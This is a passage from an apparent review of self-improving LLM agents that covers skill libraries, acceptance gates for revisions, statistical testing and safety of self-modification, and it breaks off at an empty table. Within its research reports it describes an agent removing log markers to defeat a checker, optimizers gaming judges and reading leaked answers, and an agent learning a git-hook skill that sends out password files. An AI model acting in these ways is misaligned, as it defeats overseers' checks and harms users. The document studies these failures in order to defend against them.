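The same ambiguity affects the Terminal-Bench 2 result. As the library grew from 35 to 179 skills, the number of faulty skills probably grew, but so did the amount of text in the prompt. Shang and colleagues did not test a library of 179 sound skills, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that store past attempts and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. Their driving agent, built on GPT-4o mini, retrieved only one record however many it had stored, so a larger memory did not lengthen the prompt. With 180 fixed records, it succeeded 40.5% of the time. When it stored every attempt, it ended with 2,125 records and succeeded 32.5% of the time. When it stored only attempts that matched the correct answer closely enough, it ended with 1,178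 records and succeeded 50.9% of the time. Whether adding records helped or hurt depended on their quality. The agents tended to copy whatever they retrieved, so when they copied an error and stored the result, the error could spread to later tasks.

Wang and colleagues varied the content even more directly. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Both skills in a pair covered the same material, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40% of 30 tasks with the correct skills, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with no skills. It solved six fewer tasks with incorrect skills than with correct ones, but only about one fewer than with no skills, so this test is better evidence that false skills fail to help than that they do harm.

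Length alone can lower performance somewhat. In the *SkillFusion* test, instructions that merely repeated each other lowered performance by 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 96.0% on ALFWorld with five retrieved trajectories but 91.3% with ten, perhaps because the extra ones were less relevant. A large library also makes the right skill harder to find. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), simple retrieval can start to degrade once a library holds somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills.

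Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by padding GPT-5.4's prompt with other puzzles, without their solutions. Accuracy fell only from 28.2% at about 99,000 tokens to 24.6% at 790,000, and they conclude that length did not cause the declines they had seen. But the shorter prompt was already very long. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory in their main experiment, so if the settings were otherwise the same, the first 99,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about ten points.

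Their better argument comes from WebShop, where an agent with workflows distilled from eight examples succeeded 64% of the time. With workflows from 128 examples, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory. Performance held up when the agent received the raw trajectories instead, even though these take up more room than a summary.

A lesson can be correct but not useful for later tasks. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill library that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words. Many of the rules recorded correct repairs to particular cells and would rarely help with another spreadsheet. A later edit to the same kind of library fixed a real failure but weakened an earlier rule for calculating bonuses.

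Limiting the library's size can cause a different kind of decline. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) studied an agent that discarded its least-used skills when its library was full. As the agent moved from one area of mathematics to the next, it replaced old skills that would still have been useful for earlier areas with new ones.

Hu's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, offers a weaker hint that growth is harmful. Hu tried variants of the ordinary playbook method in which the model that edits the playbook also carries its own information from one task to the next. In an experiment with a smaller model, one of these variants produced a much larger playbook and performed worse. Hu describes this only as a possible harm of uncurated growth. The variant also changed how the model wrote its advice, so the playbook's size may not have caused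 the worse performance.

Performance does not always fall as lessons accumulate, but it can fall even when the skill library is small. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 20 families of eight or nine related tasks. The agents started each family with no skills and updated their skill library after every task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 118 of the 166 tasks this way, compared with 104 without skills, and produced an average of just over one skill per family. GPT-5.3 Codex produced about as few, but its success rate fell from 52.4% without skills to 46.4% with them.

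## Testing a revision before keeping it

The skill library whose performance declined on Terminal-Bench 2 had accepted every skill the model wrote. Many systems still lack an acceptance gate, a test that a revision must pass before the agent keeps it. Of the five methods that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* compares, three save revisions without checking whether they improve performance. One of these requires only that the new document isn't empty and differs from the old one.

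### Counting repairs and regressions

A typical gate works in four steps:

1. A model proposes an edit to the current skill.
2. The agent attempts the same set of tasks with the old version and with the new one.
3. The system counts the repairs, which are tasks that only the new version solved, and the regressions, which are tasks that only the old version solved.
4. The system keeps the edit if these counts satisfy a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise the old version stays.

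SkillBoost's rule has two conditions. Let $\mathrm{Fix}(s')$ be the share of tasks that the edited skill $s'$ repairs, and $\mathrm{Regress}(s')$ the share that it breaks. The gate accepts the edit if

$$\mathrm{Fix}(s') - \mathrm{Regress}(s') > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Regress}(s') < \epsilon.$$

The edit must repair more tasks than it breaks, and the threshold $\epsilon$ limits how much it can break even then. Lin and colleagues don't include $\epsilon$ in their list of settings, so it is unclear how strict this limit was.

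In a run on spreadsheet tasks with Kimi K2.6, one edit expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150. It repaired 20 tasks and broke 23, so the gate rejected it. Testing only the previously failed tasks would have shown the 20 repairs but none of the 23 new failures.

The gate accepted an edit to a LiveMath skill for Qwen 3.7 Max. The original skill told the model to prefer the strongest statement that the hypotheses supported, and the model often picked statements that were too strong. The edit told it to analyze every option and look for an exact match. This corrected the model's answers to six of the 35 training questions and made one previously correct answer wrong, raising the score from 8 to 13.

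SkillBoost runs these tests on the whole training set, including the failures that prompted the edit. An edit that only recorded the answers to six failed questions would fix all six, break nothing and pass. The tests therefore protect directly against regressions on training tasks, but only indirectly against overfitting. SkillBoost's small gaps between training and test scores may be due more to how it writes edits than to these tests.

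Lin and colleagues also tested a version that has no gate and accepts whichever edit repairs the most failed tasks. The table's last column gives the full method's score in their main results, which should match the score in the column before it.

| Model and benchmark | Without gate | With gate | Full method, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SpreadsheetBench | 75.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
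| Kimi K2.6, SpreadsheetBench | 59.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SpreadsheetBench | 67.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, BFCL-v4 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BFCL-v4 | 37.7 | 48.5 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, BFCL-v4 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 34.7 |

In the last two rows, the two scores for the full method don't match. For Kimi K2.6 they are 13.9 points apart, while the gate appears to add only 3.8, so that row is very weak evidence about the gate. In the four rows where the scores do match, the gate adds between 3.2 and 12.5 points. Most of the improvement on spreadsheets came without the gate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0 without a skill, gained 25.7 points with the ungated version, and gained another 6.8 with the gate.

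### Testing on other tasks

A gate can check for overfitting more directly by testing the edit on tasks that did not prompt it. SkillOpt does this, as do three other designs. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for a small library of skills. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) chooses between whole libraries. Shang and colleagues built a staged gate in response to the decline they had observed.

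| Gate and benchmark | Tasks that prompt edits | Tasks that test edits | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, ALFWorld | 39 | 140 | A skill with a strictly higher score |
| SkillBrew, ALFWorld | 200 | 140 | The library with the best balance of usefulness, diversity and coverage |
| GRASP, medical records | A batch of 48 | Up to 36 from other batches | A net gain with no additional regressions |
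| Staged gate, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50 | 14 | A skill that does no harm alone and helps in combination |

In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues reject edits that make no measurable difference. Their main component tests remove the limit on edits, the record of rejected edits and the slower updates between passes, but not the gate, so these tests don't show how much the gate contributes.

GRASP has the most thorough tests of a gate. Half of the tasks in its test set are ones the agent failed earlier, and half are ones it solved. The system first reruns the current library on all of them. Let $F_0$ be the number of earlier failures that this library now solves, and $R_0$ the number of earlier successes that it now fails. With $F$ and $R$ for the same counts under the edited library, the edit passes if

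$$(F - F_0) - (R - R_0) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R \le R_0.$$

Rerunning the unchanged library matters because some earlier failures were bad luck. Suppose it now solves 4 of 18 earlier failures and fails 3 of 18 earlier successes. An edited library that solves 6 and fails 3 has a net gain of two over the unchanged library and passes. One that solves 9 and fails 4 has a net gain of four, but the gate rejects it because it fails one more earlier success than the unchanged library.

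Moll and colleagues removed parts of this design on MedAgentBench, where an agent retrieves and updates patient records. The model was gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Test score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6 |
| Full method | 88.8 |
| No limit on regressions | 81.8 |
| Tests on earlier failures only | 80.2 |
| Runs the tests, then picks an edit at random | 67.2 |
| No gate, four proposed edits per batch | 63.5 |
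| No gate, one proposed edit per batch | 40.1 |

The version that picks at random uses as much computation for testing as the full method does, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The last row exaggerates the gate's effect because it also reduces the number of proposals from four to one. With the gate and one proposal, the score was 73.4, so the gate itself accounts for about 33 of the 48.7 points between the last row and the full method. This estimate is rough because the 73.4 had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

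Moll and colleagues added the same gate to five other methods that store notes, rules or skills. With one proposal at a time, scores on familiar types of task rose by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On two types of task that the agents had never learned from, scores changed by only −1.3 to +0.7 points, whereas GRASP gained 23.7 points with the same gate. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, in which a model can change and delete skills as well as add them. This can't be the whole explanation, at least on familiar tasks, because GRASP still scored 80.2 when it could only add skills, while none of the other methods exceeded 62.2 with the gate and four proposals.

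SkillBrew writes edits to its skill library using one group of tasks, then compares the resulting libraries on another. It can always keep the current library. To measure usefulness, the system removes each retrieved skill in turn and checks how much the agent's success changes. This can undervalue duplicates, because removing either copy of a useful skill changes nothing. The system accepts a loss of up to 0.03 in measured usefulness if the new library is more diverse or covers more tasks. Over ten rounds, these losses could in principle add up to 0.3.

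With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, SkillBrew succeeded on 59.0% of test tasks, compared with 45.8% when it selected libraries by usefulness alone. Selecting by usefulness alone may have favored libraries that scored well by luck, but selecting for diversity and coverage could also have helped the agent find a relevant skill. Hu and colleagues didn't test a version that wrote and checked edits on the same tasks, so the benefit of using separate tasks is unknown.

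The staged gate keeps each new skill out of the agent's prompt until it has passed several checks. A program checks the skill's format, the agent replays 14 held-out tasks with and without it, and a model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A skill passes the replay if the agent does no worse with it than with the existing library alone. The system then adds the surviving skills one at a time, keeping each only if the average score over three replays improves. This second stage is meant to catch skills that cause harm only in combination.

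After five rounds, the agent solved 72% of the 50 tasks it had learned from, using 37 skills. Its score fell to 62% without the replay of individual skills, 64% without the selection of combinations, 68% without the model's review, and 70% without the format check.

The order is plausible, but a 10-point difference is only five tasks and a 2-point difference is one. The 62% version also still used the held-out tasks to select combinations. On 25 separate test tasks, the final library scored 44% and three hand-written skills scored 32%, a difference of three tasks.

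Such tests take a lot of compute. In GRASP, they account for 411 of the 534 model calls in each batch. Shang and colleagues' replay has to run the agent, although they describe it as needing no model calls. Attempts with their gated library averaged between 0.77 and 0.94 million tokens. If the held-out tasks are similar, testing one skill once on all 14 takes roughly 11 to 13 million tokens.

### How often a useless edit passes

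Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points. Now suppose a model proposes four edits that have no effect. The system scores each of them once and compares them with one score for the old version. All five scores come from the same distribution, so the old version comes first only one time in five, ignoring ties. The other four times, at least one useless edit beats it. Rejecting ties lowers the chance of a false acceptance only from 80% to about 76%.

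Edits with no effect do little damage, but the same noise also lets harmful edits through. An edit that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% would still beat the old version in about 27% of comparisons on 50 tasks. A 14-task gate that accepts ties, like the first stage of Shang and colleagues' gate, would accept this edit about 36% of the time, even with three runs per task. *SAGE* (2026) calls the general problem an "Optimizer's Curse" and proposes a statistical test to replace SkillOpt's rule of accepting any improvement.

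The next table shows how some changes to the test would affect the four useless edits. The figures don't account for ties, and the last column counts task attempts by all five versions.

| Rule | Chance that a useless edit passes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each task, any improvement | 80% | 250 |
| Four runs of each task, any improvement | 80% | 1,000 |
| One run, improvement of more than 10 points | 36% | 250 |
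| Four runs, improvement of more than 10 points | 7% | 1,000 |
| One run, then the winner must also beat the old version on 50 fresh tasks | 40% | 350 |

Repeating the runs doesn't help reject useless edits on its own, because there is no real difference to detect and one of the five scores still has to come first. But it makes harmful edits less likely to pass. With four runs, the edit that lowers success to 55% passes about 14% of the time instead of 27%.

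Requiring a margin takes no extra computation, but it rejects good edits. Even with four runs, an edit that raises the chance of success from 60% to 65% would meet the 10-point margin only about one time in seven.

Comparing both versions on the same tasks also reduces noise. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both, and these cancel out in a paired comparison. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the error of a paired comparison using only the share $q$ of tasks whose result changes and the net gain $\Delta$:

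$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose an edit repairs six of 50 tasks and breaks two. Then $q$ is 0.16, $\Delta$ is 0.08, and the standard error is 5.5 points. If the two versions had attempted different sets of 50 tasks, the standard error would be nearly 10 points. Pairing helps less when the agent's results are very random. If each version had an independent 60% chance of solving each task, 48% of the results would differ between versions and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

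Six repairs against two regressions is still weak evidence that a revision helps. If each of the eight changed outcomes were equally likely to be a repair or a regression, at least six would be repairs about 14% of the time.

*PACE* (2026) proposes a stricter paired test that works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit and, on each task where the two versions get different results, bets half of its holdings on the new version. A repair therefore multiplies the holdings by 1.5, and a regression halves them. With an error limit of 5%, the system accepts the edit once its holdings reach 20. If the edit is useless, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. Even with no regressions, an edit needs eight repairs to pass, so SkillBoost's LiveMath edit, with six repairs and one regression, would have failed.

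The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so the chance of accepting at least one of ten useless edits could be as high as 40%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead divides one error budget among all the tests in a run. If ten tests shared a 5% budget equally, each would get 0.5%, and the bets above would have to reach 200, which takes 14 repairs in a row. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between false acceptances, missed improvements and the cost of testing.

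Over a whole run, a strict test can lose more by rejecting good revisions than it gains by blocking bad ones. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank enquiries and solving school mathematics problems. They compared the simple rule of keeping any improvement with several stricter rules, using 16 test items. Choosing an edit on half of the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below the simple rule on average, and a rule calibrated on earlier runs finished 2.1 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. A standard significance test did clearly worse on question sorting, finishing 7.4 points below the simple rule with one model and 12.3 below with another. The first rewrite of a crude instruction was often a real improvement, and a strict test on a few items probably rejected too many of these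 rewrites.

These experiments tested revisions to short instructions for single-answer tasks. A false lesson may do more damage in an agent that acts over many steps and writes later lessons from its own trajectories.

### When validation tasks become training tasks

Repeatedly testing edits on the same validation set gradually makes it part of the training set. The model that writes the edits may never see the validation tasks, but every decision to keep or reject an edit carries some information about them into the skill. Suppose a system tests 40 useless edits on the same 50 tasks and always keeps the version with the highest score so far. Under the earlier assumptions, the final score will be about 15 points too high on average.

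Rerunning the agent on the same tasks removes the part of this error that came from lucky attempts. The rest remains because, among many edits, some happen to suit those particular tasks, and the gate tends to keep them.

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, and Hu and Tang cite two papers on it from 2015. Dwork and colleagues developed ways to reuse a held-out set by limiting how much each answer reveals about it. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that updates a competitor's score only when a new entry is better by a clear margin.

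SkillOpt gives the model that writes new edits a list of recently rejected edits and how much each lowered the validation score. Removing this list lowered test scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points, but the list also gives the model another way to fit the validation tasks.

Hu and Tang tested the final instructions on 600 held-out items to measure how much a reused validation set overstates accuracy. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy with 16 validation items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

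The problem was clearest when the starting instruction was already good. With 16 items, the newer Qwen3.5-4B appeared to gain 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on bank enquiries. But its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question sorting and didn't change on bank enquiries.

A larger validation set makes the reported score more reliable, but it doesn't always produce a better result. Increasing the set from 16 items to 256 raised held-out gains on question sorting by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, but on mathematics the difference was small enough to be chance. The larger set also required 16 times as many attempts to test each edit.

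Hu and Tang suggest that the small validation sets did not do worse partly because a lucky score is hard for later edits to beat, which blocks harmful edits as well as good ones. In one setting, they drew a new validation set for every round, and the final gain did not improve.

One remedy for the reporting problem is to keep some tasks out of every decision. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such tasks, which took only 128 attempts, a tenth as many as the run itself. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement. The 64 tasks are also no longer held out if the system uses the result to decide what to keep.

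The gates for agents reuse their tasks too. The staged gate tested all its candidates on the same 14 tasks for five rounds, and SkillBrew reused the same 140 tasks for ten rounds. GRASP takes its test tasks from earlier batches, but it goes through the same 96 tasks five times, so a task that tests one edit can prompt another. Moll and colleagues used 80 other tasks to choose the best version and 64 more for the final test, so the 88.8% score doesn't have this bias.

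### Errors that pass through a gate

A gate measures how an edit changes the score, which doesn't show whether the diagnosis behind the edit was right. It can also choose only among the proposed edits. In GRASP's main experiment, the gate rejected all four proposals in 36% of batches, and the agent learned nothing from those batches.

SkillBoost provides evidence that a gate can't make up for poor diagnosis. Lin and colleagues removed the step that traces a failure back through the agent's reasoning but kept the gate. Kimi K2.6's test score on ALFWorld fell from 70.1 to 53.8, below the 63.5 it scored without any skill. Presumably, some edits did well enough on the training tasks to pass the gate and then failed in new rooms.

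Rare regressions are also likely to get through. If an edit causes failures only in a situation that arises in 1% of tasks, a random set of 50 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing that situation. It takes about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Even if the set includes it, one regression may not be enough to reject the edit, since SkillBoost's first condition would allow it in exchange for two repairs. GRASP's limit on regressions is stricter, but it too covers only the tasks in the test set.

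Finally, a gate depends on a trustworthy score. An agent in a new environment may have no verifier, and if the verifier rewards the wrong thing, the gate will select for it, as happened with the recurring answer option in LiveMath. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) notes that when the judge counts completing a harmful task as success, SkillOpt's gate can save an edit that makes the agent better at causing harm.

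## What reliable self-modification would require

An acceptance gate keeps a revision if the agent did better with it on a sample of tasks. A stricter standard is to require proof that the revision helps.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that meets this standard. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for rewrites of the program, each paired with a proof. With $u$ for expected future utility, the proof has to establish that

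$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after finding such a proof. The right-hand side covers everything the current program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore also shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

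The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the utility function and the environment. If the axioms about the environment are false, a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite. The machine also has to pass up any improvement it can't prove. Some improvements are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

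It is much harder to prove that adding "check open surfaces before opening drawers" to a household skill would raise expected success. The proof would require deducing how the extra sentence changes a language model's choices over dozens of steps, and no practical method exists for that. It would also require true axioms about the kitchens and requests the agent will encounter, and a formal utility function that captures what its users want. Better automated theorem provers might help with the deduction, but they can't supply facts about kitchens or users.

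Wu and colleagues, in their work on statistical Gödel machines, point out that Schmidhuber's formulation already allows for uncertainty and that the difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof. They replace the proof with a statistical test on a stated objective.

### Benchmark tests instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with tests of each new version of an agent on coding benchmarks. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code, while the underlying language model's weights stay fixed.

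After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, compared with 20.0% for the original. Many of its improvements were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a specific string instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best.

Unlike a usual acceptance gate, the archive keeps every new agent that still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Twice in the SWE-bench run, a version that scored below its parent led to one that beat all its predecessors. A gate that rejected every lower-scoring version would have blocked both improvements. Keeping weak versions in an archive is fairly safe because nobody has to use them, whereas a household agent with a single skill file uses whatever it has just saved.

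The benchmark scores overstate the gain somewhat, because the best agent was selected and measured on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, so task difficulty doesn't explain why the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

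Tests on other models and benchmarks give better evidence that the agent improved. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the modified agent scored 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

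In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from pretending to use tools. Their software added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checking program flagged a call as fake if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, against instructions, which left the checker with nothing to detect. The agent couldn't see the checking program, but it controlled the log that the program read.

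### When a growing library outruns the evidence

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a more general way that a better test score can mislead, which it calls the "utility-learning tension". An edit may raise the score an agent uses to judge itself while making the agent so flexible that its data can no longer show whether it has learned anything general.

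A simple example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. A higher-degree polynomial can always fit the data at least as well as a lower-degree one. With 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a real pattern.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ on a line, it is $d+1$. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contain every rule that the agent could reach through its own modifications. Wang and colleagues prove that learning can carry a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data if and only if some finite $K$ exists with

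$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K.$$

The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that the loss from each error is bounded. Any validation data an agent uses must be independent of the training data.

They also propose a gate with two conditions. The new rule must belong to a family whose flexibility is capped in advance, and its error on the validation set must be lower by a margin:

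$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau).$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error rate on the validation set, and $\varepsilon_V$ bounds how far that rate can be from the true one for any rule in the family. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which limits how many edits the gate can accept. If the error starts at 40%, can't go below 10% and must fall by at least 5 points each time, the gate can accept at most six edits.

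A skill library with no size limit can violate the theorem's condition. An agent that stores the answer to every task and looks it up later can fit any $n$ answers with $n$ entries. Wang and colleagues therefore count retrieval memories among the edits that expand what an agent can represent.

A length limit restores the condition, because only finitely many texts fit within it, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to use. Suppose a skill has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A standard bound for finite families gives the number of validation tasks needed to estimate the success rate of every possible skill to within 5 points:

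$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left(100{,}000^{1{,}000}\right)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ million}.$$

SkillOpt used 140 validation tasks on ALFWorld, but its skills may still generalize. The bound covers every possible string of tokens, while a language model writes only a tiny fraction of them, most of which are sensible. Wang and colleagues make the same point about large neural networks, which often generalize far better than worst-case bounds suggest.

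The assumption of a fixed distribution also fits many learning agents poorly. The failure-only study drew its lessons from tasks that the agent had failed three times, then tested them on an ordinary mix of tasks. A household agent changes the rooms it will later work in. The theory gives a good reason to limit the size of a library and the number of edits, but it doesn't provide a usable limit for either.

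The guarantee for the two-part gate also requires that the gate itself stay fixed, or that any change to it preserve the same cap. Otherwise, an agent may be able to raise its score by weakening the gate, and a second gate added to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

### A judge that shares the agent's mistakes

An agent can also wrongly pass a test without altering the gate, if the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a household agent follows ExpeL's false rule that a lamp task is complete once the lamp beside the object is on. It switches on the lamp, leaves the object on the table and reports success. If the same model judges the attempt, it may well apply the same rule and approve, even though the task is not done. The model then writes the method into a skill, and the next attempt passes for the same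 reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect on question answering. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family. Even a model from a different company may not be independent enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

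Adding judges helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose three judges each approve 20% of failed attempts, and an attempt passes only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of failures pass. But if half of each judge's wrong approvals come from a misconception that all three share, all of those failures pass, and the total rises to just over 10%. A unanimous approval looks the same in both cases.

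An optimizer can also learn what raises a judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which the judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The score rose, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Some agents have nevertheless improved using evaluators they made themselves. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a model used public documentation to write a set of checks that then stayed fixed. The agent used them to decide when to retry and which experiences to remember, and beat its plain baseline. Expert labels added only a little more. *Verify by Doing* (2026) describes an evaluator that changes along with the agent but gathers its own evidence, for example by reading the relevant cells of a spreadsheet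 instead of just the headers. This also improved average performance on all three sets of tasks.

So a shared judge can be useful for learning, but in both cases the researchers measured the agent's improvement against something other than that judge. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that several systems that improve their own evaluators also still rely on an outside benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgment.

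### What has to stay outside the agent's control

For a test to count as evidence, the agent must not be able to change or read certain parts of it:

- The test tasks and their answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes agents that found earlier evaluation outputs in their workspace and read the expected answers from them.
- The program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If this has to change, someone must check the new version against outside evidence before relying on its scores.
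- The record of what happened. The agent that removed the markers never touched the scoring program. A verifier for a household task should read the state of the room from the simulator, not from the agent's account.
- The acceptance rule and the count of tests already run. Wu and colleagues put both in a protected layer, along with the evaluator and access to the test data. They note that restarting the system must not quietly reset the count, since the agent would then get extra chances to pass by luck.

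The agent can still propose tests, diagnose failures and write its own skills. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a model edits specified parts of its harness while the model itself, the evaluator and the benchmark stay fixed. Some newer systems are less restricted. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This need not be a problem as long as they cannot access the final test.

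### Revisions that raise success and cause harm

Even a trustworthy success score can miss a dangerous revision. *Practice Makes Unsafe*, by Mao and colleagues, describes a user who asks a coding agent to add a git hook, a small script that runs automatically when someone works with a code repository. The hook sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the method as a skill. In a later session, a user asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent follows the skill and sends the files again.

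Mao and colleagues use the term "skill misevolution" for cases where an agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, later retrieves that skill for a harmless task, and, by following it, causes harm that it would not have caused with its original skill library.

The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, the agent learned from nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating blocks. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with everything erased except the skill library. Four agents each ran with five learning methods, and one also ran with its own built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. All four agents used the same backbone model, MiniMax-M2.7.

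All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm (14 when a second model judged the results). Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious experience.

Success scores would not have revealed the problem. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of the new harmless tasks than without learning. For example, Codex with the AutoSkill method completed 85.3% of them and caused harm in 29.3%. In a test of two combinations, one block of three malicious tasks raised completion from 30.0% to 55.3% and harm from 16.0% to 35.3%. The same skills contained both useful and dangerous steps.

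These rates don't measure how often misevolution happens in ordinary use, because half of the learning tasks were deliberately malicious. Each combination also had only 75 tasks in the new session, so the smallest rates mean little. OpenClaw with one method caused harm in one task (1.3%), the same rate as with no learning.

Mao and colleagues also tested defenses, including their own, SafeEvolve. In SafeEvolve, a model examines each new skill and its history for unsafe passages. A second model may delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. When the agent looks for a skill, the system favors useful, low-risk ones, and retires skills that lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on some harmless tasks. The "usefulness only" version has the same controls but no safety signals. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for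 OpenClaw. The table gives percentages for the new session, averaged over two learning methods.

| Defense | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

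SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it lowered task completion by 12.7 points. SecureClaw may be the better choice because it allowed harm in only one more task out of 150 and completed 29 more. However, SafeEvolve removed far more of the unsafe skills from use, which could matter over a longer period. None of the defenses did much to stop the agents from carrying out malicious requests. The agents completed 70.4% of these requests without a defense and 66.0% with SafeEvolve.

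An agent can also learn unsafe habits from harmless requests. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal assistants ordinary tasks that rewarded speed, completeness or consistency, and let them revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

On the final tests, the assistants that had learned completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that had not. They also had safety failures in 43.9% of tests, while the others had none. The safety comparison is misleading on its own, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the assistant that had learned was unsafe. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks tried in the search, the safety failure rates were 32.2% for assistants that had learned and 24.3% for the others. Even that gap may be too large,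 since the search kept moving toward tasks that would widen it.

A gate therefore needs a separate safety test, and a higher success score should not make up for failing it. The test has to include harmless tasks in new contexts, because the git hook and the careless tool caused harm on such tasks.

### What each safeguard catches

Some harmful revisions will pass any test, so developers also use safeguards that limit the damage or help someone find the cause. They catch different errors:

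| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
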